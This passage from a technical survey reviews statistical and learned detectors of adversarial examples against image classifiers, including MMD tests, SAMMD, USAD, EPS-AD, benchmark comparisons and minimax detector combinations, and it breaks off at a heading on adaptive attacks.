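An MMD value means little by itself because it depends on the kernel and the data. A permutation test finds out how large it would be by chance:

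1. Calculate MMD² for the reference images and the incoming batch.
2. Pool all the images and deal them at random into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate MMD² for the new groups, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the observed value exceeds at least 95% of the reshuffled values (for α = 5%).

If the incoming images are clean, the original grouping is like any other random grouping, so it has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%.

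Suppose a defender has four clean reference images and receives four attacked ones. The kernel gives 0.8 for two images of the same kind and 0.2 for a clean and an attacked image, so MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2. There are 70 ways to deal eight images into two groups of four:

| Where the attacked images land | Number of deals | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| All four in the same group | 2 | 1.20 |
| Three in one group, one in the other | 32 | 0.15 |
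| Two in each group | 36 | −0.20 |

Values can be negative because the averages leave out each image's similarity to itself. Only 2 of the 70 deals reach the observed value, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, and the test rejects the null hypothesis. With three images in each group, there would be only 20 deals, and the p-value could not fall below 10% however different the groups were.

### The original test

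Grosse and colleagues introduced statistical tests for adversarial examples in the same paper as their classifier with an extra class. They first used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far attacks move a set of MNIST digits from the training data. The MMD was 0.105 for clean test digits, 0.281 for FGSM examples at ε = 0.07 and 0.603 at ε = 0.275. JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels per image, raised it only to 0.14. Mirrored digits, which involve no attack, reached 0.306, more than the weaker FGSM examples, because MMD measures any difference from the training data, whatever its cause.

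For the test itself, they used a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 resamplings and a significance level of 5%. They considered an attack confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected all 200 random batches of that size. The victims included neural networks, support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees. Two of the attacks were designed for the last two kinds of model. The required batch sizes were:

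| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN (Android applications) | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA (blood samples) | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at a 5% significance level. The decision-tree attack on MNIST changed an average of one pixel per digit, which explains why the test could not detect it even with 500 examples.

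These results come from conditions that made detection easier. Every input in the attacked batches was adversarial, and the FGSM perturbation on MNIST was large. DREBIN's features can only be 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between, so a much simpler check would also have caught these inputs, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried to reduce the batch size by testing each class separately. Grouping MNIST digits by their original class lowered the number of JSMA examples needed from 100 to 50. But a defender knows only the class that the classifier predicts for an attacked digit, not its original class. They favour grouping by predicted class in the paper's text, but their table shows no improvement for JSMA on MNIST with that grouping.

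### A better kernel

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that the plain MMD test failed on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with six attacks, got the same result, and attributed the failure to three weaknesses of the test.

The first is the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives every pixel the same weight, so the differences between photographs of different scenes drown out a faint perturbation. Gao and colleagues therefore also compare the activations φ of the victim classifier's second-to-last layer:

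k(x, y) = [(1 − δ) · s(φ(x), φ(y)) + δ] · q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on activations, q is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Two images now count as very similar only if both their pixels and their activations are similar. In this layer, clean images form separate groups by class, but attacked images do not. The constant δ keeps some weight on the pixels, so the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

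The second weakness is that earlier users did not tune the kernel. Gao and colleagues choose δ and the widths of both Gaussians to maximise

MMD² / (standard deviation of its estimate).

A kernel that gives an MMD² of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005 is better than one that gives 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, because random variation is less likely to hide the difference. The method tunes the kernel on one part of the incoming batch and tests the rest. It needs no examples labelled as attacks, although surveys classify MMD as a supervised detector. It needs a lot of data, and the main experiments used 500 incoming images for tuning and up to 500 more for the test.

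The third weakness concerns dependence between inputs. A permutation test assumes that the images are independent, but an attacker may submit several altered versions of the same photograph. Dependent images carry less information than their number suggests, so the test can find differences that are only chance and raise too many false alarms. The same could happen with clean data, for example successive frames of a video. Gao and colleagues replace the shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each image's contribution by a random number Wₜ:

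Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · (new random value).

A large l makes neighbouring numbers similar, which imitates dependence between neighbouring images. Gao and colleagues report that the bootstrap brought false alarms back to the intended level. However, they used l = 0.2, for which e^(−1/l) is only 0.007. Neighbouring numbers were therefore almost independent, so this setting allows for very little dependence between images.

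The improved test, SAMMD, wrongly rejected 5.3% of clean batches on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. It detected more attacked batches than the other valid tests for all six attacks on CIFAR-10. It also worked when the activations came from a different network than the one under attack, which Gao and colleagues attribute to adversarial examples transferring between networks.

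A tuned discrepancy can be used to train a denoiser as well as to detect attacks. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) first tunes the MMD to separate clean from attacked images, then trains a denoiser to reduce that same MMD while keeping the classification correct. Training the denoiser requires attacked images.

### Smaller batches

SAMMD still needs large batches. On CIFAR-10, with PGD perturbations of up to 4 levels out of 255, Zhou and colleagues found that it detected 83.2% of batches of 50 attacked images but only 29.2% of batches of 10. They argue that MMD is the wrong measure because it mainly responds to a shift in the average position of a group's features, while attacks may change how widely the features spread or how stable they are. Their test, USAD, measures both spread and stability.

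The first measure, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the two groups. With a Gaussian kernel, a group's spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the discrepancy is (V of the reference − V of the batch)². If the average similarity is 0.6 among the reference images and 0.3 among the images in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the discrepancy is 0.09.

The second measure uses a covariance matrix for each image, which records how the image's activations vary together when random noise is added to it several times. The measure is the MMD between the clean and incoming sets of matrices. Roth's noise test is similar but uses logits. USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to information they share, and runs a permutation test on the result.

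The table gives the share of batches that each test rejected at the 5% significance level. MMD-DUAL is an earlier test that combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 inputs, all attacked | 20 inputs, all attacked | 50 inputs, 20 attacked | 50 inputs, 10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 27.4% | 6.8% |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% |
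| Noise measure alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 14.2% | 6.6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% |

A test at this level rejects about 5% of clean batches, so SAMMD and MMD-DUAL were practically useless when only 10 of the 50 inputs were attacked. USAD did much better, but the variance discrepancy alone did better still. Adding the noise measure weakened the test in these comparisons, although it may make the test harder to evade. Mixed batches are more realistic because most traffic is clean. An attacker who hides one altered image among hundreds of ordinary ones would probably escape all these tests.

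Zhou and colleagues also show how to calculate each input's contribution to the two measures. An operator could use these contributions to decide which inputs in a rejected batch to examine first, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. They acknowledge that a harmless change in the data can also trigger the test, but report an experiment in which the two measures still separated harmlessly shifted batches from attacked ones.

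### The expected perturbation score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, adapt MMD to single inputs with the help of a diffusion model. Such a model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To do this, it learns how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. The direction and size of this change are the gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability density, ∇ₓ log p(x), which statisticians call the score. An improbable image should have an unusual score, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the score at a single point carries too little information for reliable detection. They therefore average it over many noise levels t:

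EPS(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x),

where pₜ is the density of images after noise of level t has blurred the distribution.

In a one-dimensional example, clean data are single numbers that follow a standard bell curve around 0. The score at x is −x, and adding noise with variance v changes it to −x/(1 + v). For noise variances of 0, 1 and 3, a typical value of 0.5 has scores of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, with an average of −0.29. An unusual value of 3 has scores of −3, −1.5 and −0.75, with an average of −1.75. The unusual value stands out at every noise level, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right level. For an image, the EPS is a vector with one entry for each colour value.

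EPS-AD calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the expected perturbation score (EPS) of the test image and those of a set of clean images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that this discrepancy is larger between clean and adversarial images than among clean ones. When the detector tests a single image with a kernel that gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself, the first two terms of the MMD formula are the same for every input, so the detector ranks inputs by their average similarity to the clean images. Feinman's kernel density works similarly but compares activations instead of EPS vectors.

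EPS-AD is a test in a weaker sense than Gao's because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it has no built-in limit on false alarms. A defender would have to set its threshold using additional clean images, as with most unsupervised detectors.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses EPS to repair images by purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's perturbation. Too much noise destroys the picture, so the method sets the amount separately for each image. It calculates the average length of the EPS vector for 5,000 clean images and adds more noise to an image whose EPS length is far from that average.

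### The variance of late principal components

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a much simpler check on single inputs that needs no neural network. It uses principal component analysis, which for CIFAR-10 gives 3,072 components, ordered by how much clean images vary along them. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) shows that most of the variation lies along the first few. The late components contain fine detail that people hardly notice, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacks disturb them abnormally.

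The detector first whitens the image by dividing its coordinate along each component by the standard deviation of clean images along that component. Like the Mahalanobis distance, this magnifies changes in directions where clean images barely vary. The detector then calculates the variance of the image's coordinates along the late components and flags the image if this variance is too high for a clean one.

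Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with FGSM and an iterative attack, and the variance was often higher for attacked images. But ordinary camera noise also spreads over all components, so a grainy photograph could fail the test.

The detector in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* instead randomly changes an image's coordinates along the late components and rebuilds the image, to check whether the original was close to a class boundary. The method assumes that adversarial examples lie near a boundary. This is plausible for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, but in Roth's measurements, attacked images were on average farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones.

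### Typical of the wrong class

The variance test ignores the predicted class, which is central to anomaly detection of attacks (ADA), the detector Miller and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Classify* (2017). They reason that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can change an image only a little. The attacked image should therefore be atypical of its new class, as the Mahalanobis detector also assumes, and still too typical of its original class.

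The basic version, as a follow-up with the same main title, *When Not to Classify* (2018), sets it out, models how the activations of one layer are distributed for clean training images of each class. It then works as follows:

1. Note the class that the classifier predicts.
2. Record the input's activations at the chosen layer.
3. Among all other classes, find the one whose model gives these activations the highest density. This is the likely original class.
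4. Take the densities for the predicted and the likely original class and rescale them to add up to 1. Do the same with the classifier's probabilities for these two classes.
5. Measure how far the two pairs differ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier's rescaled probabilities are 0.95 for "gibbon" and 0.05 for "panda". For a real gibbon, the rescaled densities might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.05) = 0.02. For the attacked panda, they might be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a divergence of 1.91.

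Comparing two classes should reduce false alarms on unusual but harmless images. A badly lit photograph of a gibbon may be far from the average gibbon, so the Mahalanobis detector could flag it, but ADA will pass it if it resembles other classes even less. However, the rescaling in step 4 discards how improbable the activations are overall. If an attack produces activations unlike those of any clean image but still nine times as probable for a gibbon as for a panda, the rescaled densities are again 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence is as low as for the real gibbon.

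## Does a detector need to have seen attacks?

Meng and Chen argued for training detectors on clean images alone, since a defender can't collect examples of attacks nobody has invented yet. But many attacks already exist, and a defender who ignores them loses information about what to look for. Several research groups have compared supervised and unsupervised detectors. How to interpret their results depends partly on what counts as having seen an attack.

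### Where attacks enter a detector

Attacked inputs can influence a detector at several points:

| What the attacked inputs determine | Example | What would remain without them |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Metzen's network on the activations | Nothing usable |
| A few weights that combine scores | LID, the Mahalanobis detector | The scores, each with a threshold from clean data |
| The thresholds | Roth's noise test | The same test with thresholds from clean data |
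| The settings | Feature squeezing, with the best squeezers picked after testing | A working detector, perhaps with worse settings |
| Nothing | The permutation test on a batch | The whole test |

The detectors in the top two rows are clearly supervised. A threshold chosen with attacked images is also a fitted parameter, but researchers rarely count it as one.

Aldahdooh and colleagues classify LID as both supervised and unsupervised in the same survey. They list it as supervised because a logistic regression trained on attacks makes the final decision, but later name it as an example when they praise unsupervised detectors for modelling normal data. Each label fits part of the detector, since only the regression learns from attacks.

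The survey's classification of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test as supervised is less justified, because the test uses adversarial examples only as the inputs being tested.

Other detectors train on substitutes for attacks. AdvCheck uses images with random noise, and Perturbation Forgery uses synthetic noise. These detectors still learn what a disturbed image looks like, so they may share the weakness of supervised detectors if real attacks differ from the substitutes.

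How the defender uses attacks also affects how the detector can fail. If the defender uses them only to set a threshold, a new attack may fall on the wrong side of it, but moving the threshold can fix this. A detector whose weights are trained on attacks can instead learn the wrong direction. For example, after training on one attack, Ma's regression on dropout uncertainty ranked images from a different attack below clean ones, and no choice of threshold would have fixed that.

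### A benchmark of eight detectors

In the broadest comparison, from 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested three supervised and five unsupervised detectors on the same four victim classifiers. The supervised detectors were kernel density combined with dropout uncertainty, LID, and Kherchouche's detector, which computes natural scene statistics (NSS) from the pixels. The unsupervised detectors were feature squeezing, MagNet, deep neural rejection (DNR), SFAD and NIC.

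The victims for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 were small convolutional networks. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, the victim was a 201-layer DenseNet with an accuracy of 65%. Each dataset had 17 to 19 white-box attack settings, covering FGSM, BIM, PGD under three norms, CW, DeepFool and JSMA. The table gives average detection rates for these attacks, with average false positive rates in brackets:

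| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 53.0% (2.3%) | 46.3% (3.9%) | 48.7% (8.6%) | 30.6% (1.9%) |
| LID | 76.1% (1.2%) | 67.1% (10.0%) | 58.5% (10.8%) | 45.9% (8.1%) |
| NSS | 77.2% (0.0%) | 47.9% (6.6%) | 54.2% (0.5%) | 44.8% (21.9%) |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% (5.3%) | 43.9% (5.1%) | 35.1% (5.1%) | 28.6% (5.3%) |
| MagNet | 78.7% (0.2%) | 10.1% (0.8%) | 40.4% (0.5%) | 1.2% (0.9%) |
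| DNR | 67.2% (10.0%) | 27.2% (10.0%) | 34.5% (10.0%) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90.0% (10.8%) | 51.7% (10.9%) | 49.8% (11.0%) | 35.5% (16.4%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 78.7% (10.1%) | 85.7% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) |

These differences have little to do with whether a detector was trained on attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst detectors are both unsupervised, and the three supervised ones rank between them. NIC has the highest detection rate on every dataset, but it also wrongly flags about one in ten clean images.

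NIC's result on Tiny-ImageNet is hard to believe. It caught exactly 100% of the examples from all 17 white-box attacks and four black-box attacks, including perturbations much like those it often missed on CIFAR-10. A difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared could produce this result, but the published description does not show whether there was one.

The black-box attacks were Square Attack, HopSkipJump, an attack that changes a few pixels, and one that only shifts and rotates the image. For the grey-box tests, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran most of the white-box attacks on a surrogate and passed the results to the victim. The surrogates for the three smaller datasets had the victim's architecture with one extra dropout layer, while the one for Tiny-ImageNet was a different network. In each cell, the first figure is the average detection rate for black-box attacks and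 the second is the average for attacks from the surrogate:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 63.7% / 51.5% | 33.5% / 26.0% | 77.1% / 24.5% | 11.8% / 8.2% |
| LID | 66.7% / 68.8% | 88.8% / 30.4% | 68.0% / 46.3% | 40.8% / 13.2% |
| NSS | 53.9% / 85.6% | 22.8% / 46.8% | 68.0% / 51.1% | 43.1% / 53.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.4% / 95.1% | 47.9% / 44.5% | 75.1% / 33.4% | 27.8% / 24.9% |
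| MagNet | 68.6% / 88.4% | 24.5% / 13.8% | 23.7% / 17.9% | 22.8% / 1.3% |
| DNR | 70.2% / 65.5% | 45.5% / 29.3% | 48.7% / 38.1% | not tested |
| SFAD | 99.1% / 93.3% | 93.0% / 65.5% | 95.1% / 56.3% | 73.9% / 66.3% |
| NIC | 99.9% / not tested | 58.2% / not tested | 79.8% / not tested | 100% / not tested |

SFAD did very well against black-box attacks, and on the three colour datasets it did better against attacks from a surrogate model than against white-box attacks. But LID's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half when the attacks came from a surrogate.

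### When the attack comes from another network

The averages hide how abrupt that fall was. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD with an L∞ limit of 16 levels out of 255:

| Detector | White-box | From a surrogate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LID | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| NSS | 93.2% | 91.2% | 6.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.2% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
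| MagNet | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| DNR | 25.1% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | 52.9% | 8.9% | 10.9% |

LID had been trained on white-box examples of this attack. It detected almost all such examples, but almost none of those that the same algorithm produced on a nearly identical network. Lu, Chen and Yu had reported a similar failure in 2018.

A likely explanation is that PGD pushes an image far into the wrong class of the network it attacks. A white-box example therefore produces extreme activations in the victim classifier. An example made on a surrogate is extreme for the surrogate but may only just fool the victim, so its activations in the victim look more ordinary. Feature squeezing's detection rate for BIM with a limit of 8 rose from 8.7% to 54.2%, which fits this explanation if the surrogate's examples left the victim with a less stable prediction. The explanation would also account for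 LID keeping most of its detection rate against FGSM, which takes only one step and so can't push an image as far.

NSS analyzes only the pixels, and the perturbation is about as large whichever network the attacker uses, which would explain why NSS lost only two percentage points. SFAD and DNR never trained on attacks, yet their detection rates fell below their false positive rates, so avoiding attacked images in training did not protect them. In this test, the signal a detector used mattered more than whether it had trained on attacks.

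However, the figures probably overstate LID's failure. Its false positive rate was only 0.3%, far below the rate of about 10% for SFAD and DNR. Its threshold separated clean images from extreme white-box examples, and a lower one might have caught many of the surrogate's examples with an acceptable number of false alarms. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not publish AUROC figures that could show whether it would have.

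### What NSS learned from one attack

NSS is a better test of how well a detector trained on one attack detects others, because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it only on PGD under the L∞ norm, at six strengths. On CIFAR-10, it detected 87.6% to 99.9% of FGSM examples, which are similar to its training data. It detected only 5.3% to 13.7% of PGD examples under the L1 and L2 norms, compared with a false positive rate of 6.6%. It detected 1.5% of Square Attack's examples, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 6.6% of images at random.

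The L1 and L2 attacks were much smaller than the L∞ attacks, which may partly explain why the detector seemed unable to recognise the same attack under another norm. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, an L∞ limit of 0.03125 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.03125 × √3072, or about 1.7. The L2 attacks in the benchmark had limits of 0.25 to 0.5.

Later measurements separate the two explanations. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, trained NSS on PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.03125 and tested it on L2 attacks of increasing size:

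| PGD attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| L∞, limit 0.03125 (as in training) | 0.923 |
| L2, limit 0.25 | 0.559 |
| L2, limit 0.5 | 0.683 |
| L2, limit 1 | 0.844 |
| L2, limit 1.5 | 0.928 |
| L2, limit 2 | 0.968 |

When the L2 attack's perturbations were about the same overall size as those in the training examples, NSS detected them just as well, so the change of norm was not the main obstacle. The detector generalised to perturbations of similar size and texture, but not to fainter ones. It still failed completely on Square Attack, with an AUROC of 0.094, perhaps because that attack adds uniform patches of colour instead of fine noise.

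### How far to trust the benchmark

The detectors' false positive rates in the benchmark differ too much for the detectors to be ranked. On CIFAR-10, NIC flagged 10.1% of clean images and MagNet 0.8%. Aldahdooh and colleagues had intended a 5% false positive rate for MagNet, so it ran at a much stricter threshold than planned. They also tested MagNet with its reconstruction error alone, without the detectors that compare predictions, which work better against small perturbations.

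For kernel density and LID, Aldahdooh and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each attack on 70% of the data, then tested it on the remaining 30% with the same attack. This gave the two detectors an advantage that no real defender has. Their white-box and black-box figures therefore measure detection of known attacks, whereas the unsupervised detectors had not trained on any attacks.

Despite this advantage, the two detectors sometimes flagged nothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, LID's detection and false positive rates were both zero for five of the 17 white-box attacks, and kernel density's were both zero for seven. The detectors' training data included a harmless noisy copy of each image, so only a third of the inputs were attacked. If the scores carry little information, a regression will put every input's probability of being attacked at about one third, which is below the usual threshold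 of 0.5. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the kernel bandwidth and the dropout measure. A threshold chosen for a fixed false positive rate would have produced some detections, so the published averages may understate what the two detectors can do.

The benchmark's researchers had also helped develop two of the detectors they tested. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges had designed SFAD, and three of the benchmark's four researchers had worked on NSS. Researchers tend to know the best settings for their own methods, though this doesn't make the results wrong, and NSS did badly on many attacks. The team said it left NIC's one-class classifiers untuned because tuning them was too laborious.

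None of the attackers in the benchmark knew about the detectors, so it can't show which detectors would survive an adaptive attack. The benchmark is also dated, since the newest of its eight detectors was about as old as the survey, and methods such as FeatureLens, U-CAN and *A Few Large Shifts* came years later. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that supervised detectors generally do better on attacks they know, and that researchers should concentrate on unsupervised ones because nobody can anticipate every attack. Their results support the concern about unknown attacks more than the case for unsupervised detectors, most of which also missed a large share of the attacks.

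### Several attacks on the same image

In *MEAD*, Granese and colleagues trained each supervised detector once, on PGD examples with an L∞ limit of 0.03125, and tested it on every attack. This removed the advantage of training and testing on the same attack. They also applied their stricter criterion, which requires a detector to flag every successful attack on an image.

To make the attacks more varied, they changed what the attacker tries to maximise. Gradient attacks normally raise the classifier's loss for the correct label. Granese and colleagues added three other objectives. Two of them measure how far the class probabilities have moved from those for the clean image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance. The third, which they call Gini impurity, measures only how undecided the classifier is:

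G = 1 − √(Σ pⱼ²),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. For two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a G of 0.01, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.29. An attack that maximises G therefore moves an image towards a class boundary, while the usual loss drives it deep into a wrong class.

In a small experiment, supervised detectors were less accurate on attacks that used a different loss from the ones they were trained on. Granese and colleagues drew 600 points from two overlapping groups in a plane, trained a classifier to separate the groups, and attacked it with PGD. A detector trained on attacks with the usual loss was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on attacks with the usual loss. A detector trained on both was 79.8% accurate on Gini attacks and 66.3% accurate on the usual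 ones. On each kind of attack, it was less accurate than the detector trained only on that kind but more accurate than the one trained only on the other.

Unsupervised detectors were also sensitive to the attack's objective. Against L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an average AUROC of 0.928 when the attacks used the usual loss and 0.735 when they used Gini impurity. LID's average rose from 0.696 to 0.889. Granese and colleagues suggest that images near a class boundary are easy to mistake for natural ones. Feature squeezing may also have a smaller change to measure, because squeezing an image can't shift as much probability between classes when the classifier is already undecided.

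The main test used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network as the CIFAR-10 victim. The table gives the results for simultaneous attacks, averaged over the groups of attacks. The false positive rates apply at a threshold that catches 95% of the attacked images:

| Detector | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, false positives | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.907 | 29.3% | 0.718 | 66.1% |
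| Kernel density and uncertainty | 0.515 | 93.9% | 0.530 | 95.2% |
| LID | 0.854 | 41.1% | 0.640 | 81.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.728 | 71.3% | 0.664 | 73.6% |
| MagNet | 0.934 | 29.8% | 0.646 | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, LID, feature squeezing and MagNet score within 0.03 of each other. Granese and colleagues conclude that most supervised and unsupervised detectors perform about equally well when the attack is not known in advance, with NSS as the exception. None of these detectors would be usable at this standard, since even NSS would have to reject two thirds of clean photographs to catch 95% of the attacked ones.

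Granese and colleagues point out that groups under the L∞ norm combine several algorithms, while a group under the L1 norm contains only PGD with four objectives. More attacks give the detector more chances to miss one, so a low average score under L∞ does not mean that those attacks are individually harder to detect.

The result is also limited because each supervised detector was trained on attacks from one algorithm, at one strength and under one norm. The experiment shows that detectors trained this way do not generalise well, but it leaves open whether detectors trained on more varied attacks would.

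### Combining detectors trained on different attacks

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues tried to cover more kinds of attack in training by using four small detectors instead of one large one. Each was a network that took the victim classifier's logits as input and was trained on PGD examples made with a different one of the four objectives. Each network was poor at detecting some of the other attacks. The one trained on Gini examples, for instance, detected nothing against one L1 attack that used the Fisher-Rao objective.

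The difficulty is that a defender doesn't know which of the four to believe. The method therefore looks, separately for every input, for a compromise probability q that is not too far from any of the four answers. If qₖ is the probability of an attack according to network k, it chooses the q that makes

max over k of D(qₖ ‖ q)

as small as possible, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a minimax rule, because it minimises the worst case. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues prove that the solution is a weighted average of the four answers, with weights that change from input to input.

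The rule differs from an ordinary average in how it treats a lone alarm:

| Probabilities from the four networks | Ordinary average | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With only two possible answers, attack or no attack, the network furthest from q on either side determines the worst case, so the result depends only on the highest and lowest of the four probabilities. A single specialist can therefore have real influence when it recognises an attack that the others miss. But three networks that detect an attack have no more influence than one, and one badly calibrated network can distort the result for every input.

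In tests with simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination had a higher AUROC than NSS in 19 of 24 groups. Some of the results were:

| Attack group on CIFAR-10 | NSS | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1, limit 5 | 0.485 | 0.621 |
| PGD, L1, limit 40 | 0.761 | 0.921 |
| DeepFool | 0.570 | 0.819 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.661 | 0.861 |
| CW, L2 | 0.564 | 0.534 |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞, limit 0.0625 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
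| PGD, FGSM, BIM and Square Attack, L∞, limit 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.889 |
| Shifts and rotations | 0.885 | 0.827 |

The largest gap, in the group that includes Square Attack, exaggerates NSS's weakness. NSS detected the group's other attacks almost perfectly when they were tested one at a time, but it failed under the strict count because that also requires catching Square Attack. The comparison also favours the combination, because its four networks were trained on the same four objectives used in the test, and on perturbations four times as large as those in NSS's training set.

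The results for DeepFool, HopSkipJump, and shifts and rotations are more informative. None of the four networks had trained on these attacks, yet the combination reached an AUROC above 0.8 on each. Supervised training can therefore help detect attacks that use quite different algorithms from those seen in training, but not all such attacks, since the CW result is close to chance.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues also added NSS to the pool as a fifth detector. In the group with an L∞ limit of 0.03125, the five detectors together reached an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.823 for the four networks and 0.830 for NSS alone. But they report this comparison only for the five groups in which NSS alone had beaten the four networks combined. Since extreme outputs decide the result, adding NSS might make the combination worse where NSS performs badly, as it does against Square Attack.

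### Separating the measurement from the decision

If a detector's measurement doesn't require attack examples, a defender can decide later whether to train the final decision on them. For example, the topological detector by Goibert and colleagues examines only the connections that training has barely strengthened. The choice depends only on the network, so neither clean nor attacked inputs affect it.

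For each input, the detector adds these connections to an empty graph in order of the signal they carry, starting with the strongest. It records the strength at which each connected group of neurons appears and the strength at which that group merges into an older one. Suppose neurons A and B have a connection of strength 0.9, C and D one of 0.7, and B and C one of 0.4. The group AB appears at 0.9 and CD at 0.7, and CD merges into AB at 0.4. The list of these values, called a persistence diagram, has two entries, one for each group.

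Goibert and colleagues expected attacked inputs to produce more entries, because their activity spreads more widely over these neglected connections. On a small network for MNIST, the number of entries alone visibly separated PGD examples from clean digits. A defender could set a threshold on that number using only clean digits. The difference was harder to see in larger networks, so for those they compared whole diagrams and classified them with a support vector machine.

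They also gave a classifier the raw strengths of the selected connections without the diagram. This simpler version was competitive with LID and the Mahalanobis detector on small networks, but it worked only for simple models or attacks. The full method's better results therefore come partly from the diagram and not just from the trained classifier.

Newer methods try to make supervised detectors generalize better. AED-PADA uses domain adaptation, which applies what a model has learned from one kind of data to another. GraphRectify, from October 2026, deals with transferring detectors between networks. The two address different problems, since a detector may face a new attack on the same classifier or a familiar attack on a new one.

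### A comparison that could settle the question

Nearly all the comparisons so far change several things at once. When NIC beats LID, the cause could be the training data, the signal, the number of layers or the threshold. A better-controlled experiment would build two detectors from one measurement, such as LID at every layer. One would learn the normal range from clean images alone, and the other would also train on attacks. Both would get their thresholds from the same additional clean images, at a false positive rate of perhaps 1%.

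The attacks held out for testing would have to work differently from the training attacks. Training on BIM and testing on PGD proves little because the two are so similar. A harder split would use gradient attacks for training and Square Attack, HopSkipJump and rotations for testing. Perturbation size should vary separately from the algorithm, because in the NSS results it explained most of the apparent failure to generalise across norms. Some of the attacks should also be generated on a surrogate model.

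The experiment should then increase the number of training attacks from one to many and report results separately for each held-out attack, since an average can hide an attack whose examples the detector scores as less suspicious than clean inputs. If the supervised version still did worse than the unsupervised one on held-out attacks after training on a dozen others, that would strongly support Meng and Chen's argument. If it did as well or better, there would be little reason to leave known attacks out of training.

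## Do detectors work against an attacker who knows about them?

Sceptics argue that an attacker can fool a detector just as they fool the classifier, because a detector is also a model that turns an input into an output. A detection rate of 99% applies only to the adversarial examples that a particular attack produced. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose any image within the distance limit, and needs only one that gets a wrong label and passes the detector. On this view, tests with unaware attackers, which supply most of the evidence in the previous sections, show little about security. Researchers have found that many published detectors, both supervised and unsupervised, lost most of their power under adaptive attack.

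The failure of existing detectors does not rule out a better one. But Tramèr (2021) proves, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to some distance could build a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that distance. Since nobody knows how to build very robust classifiers, a claim to have a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have a very robust classifier.

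### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

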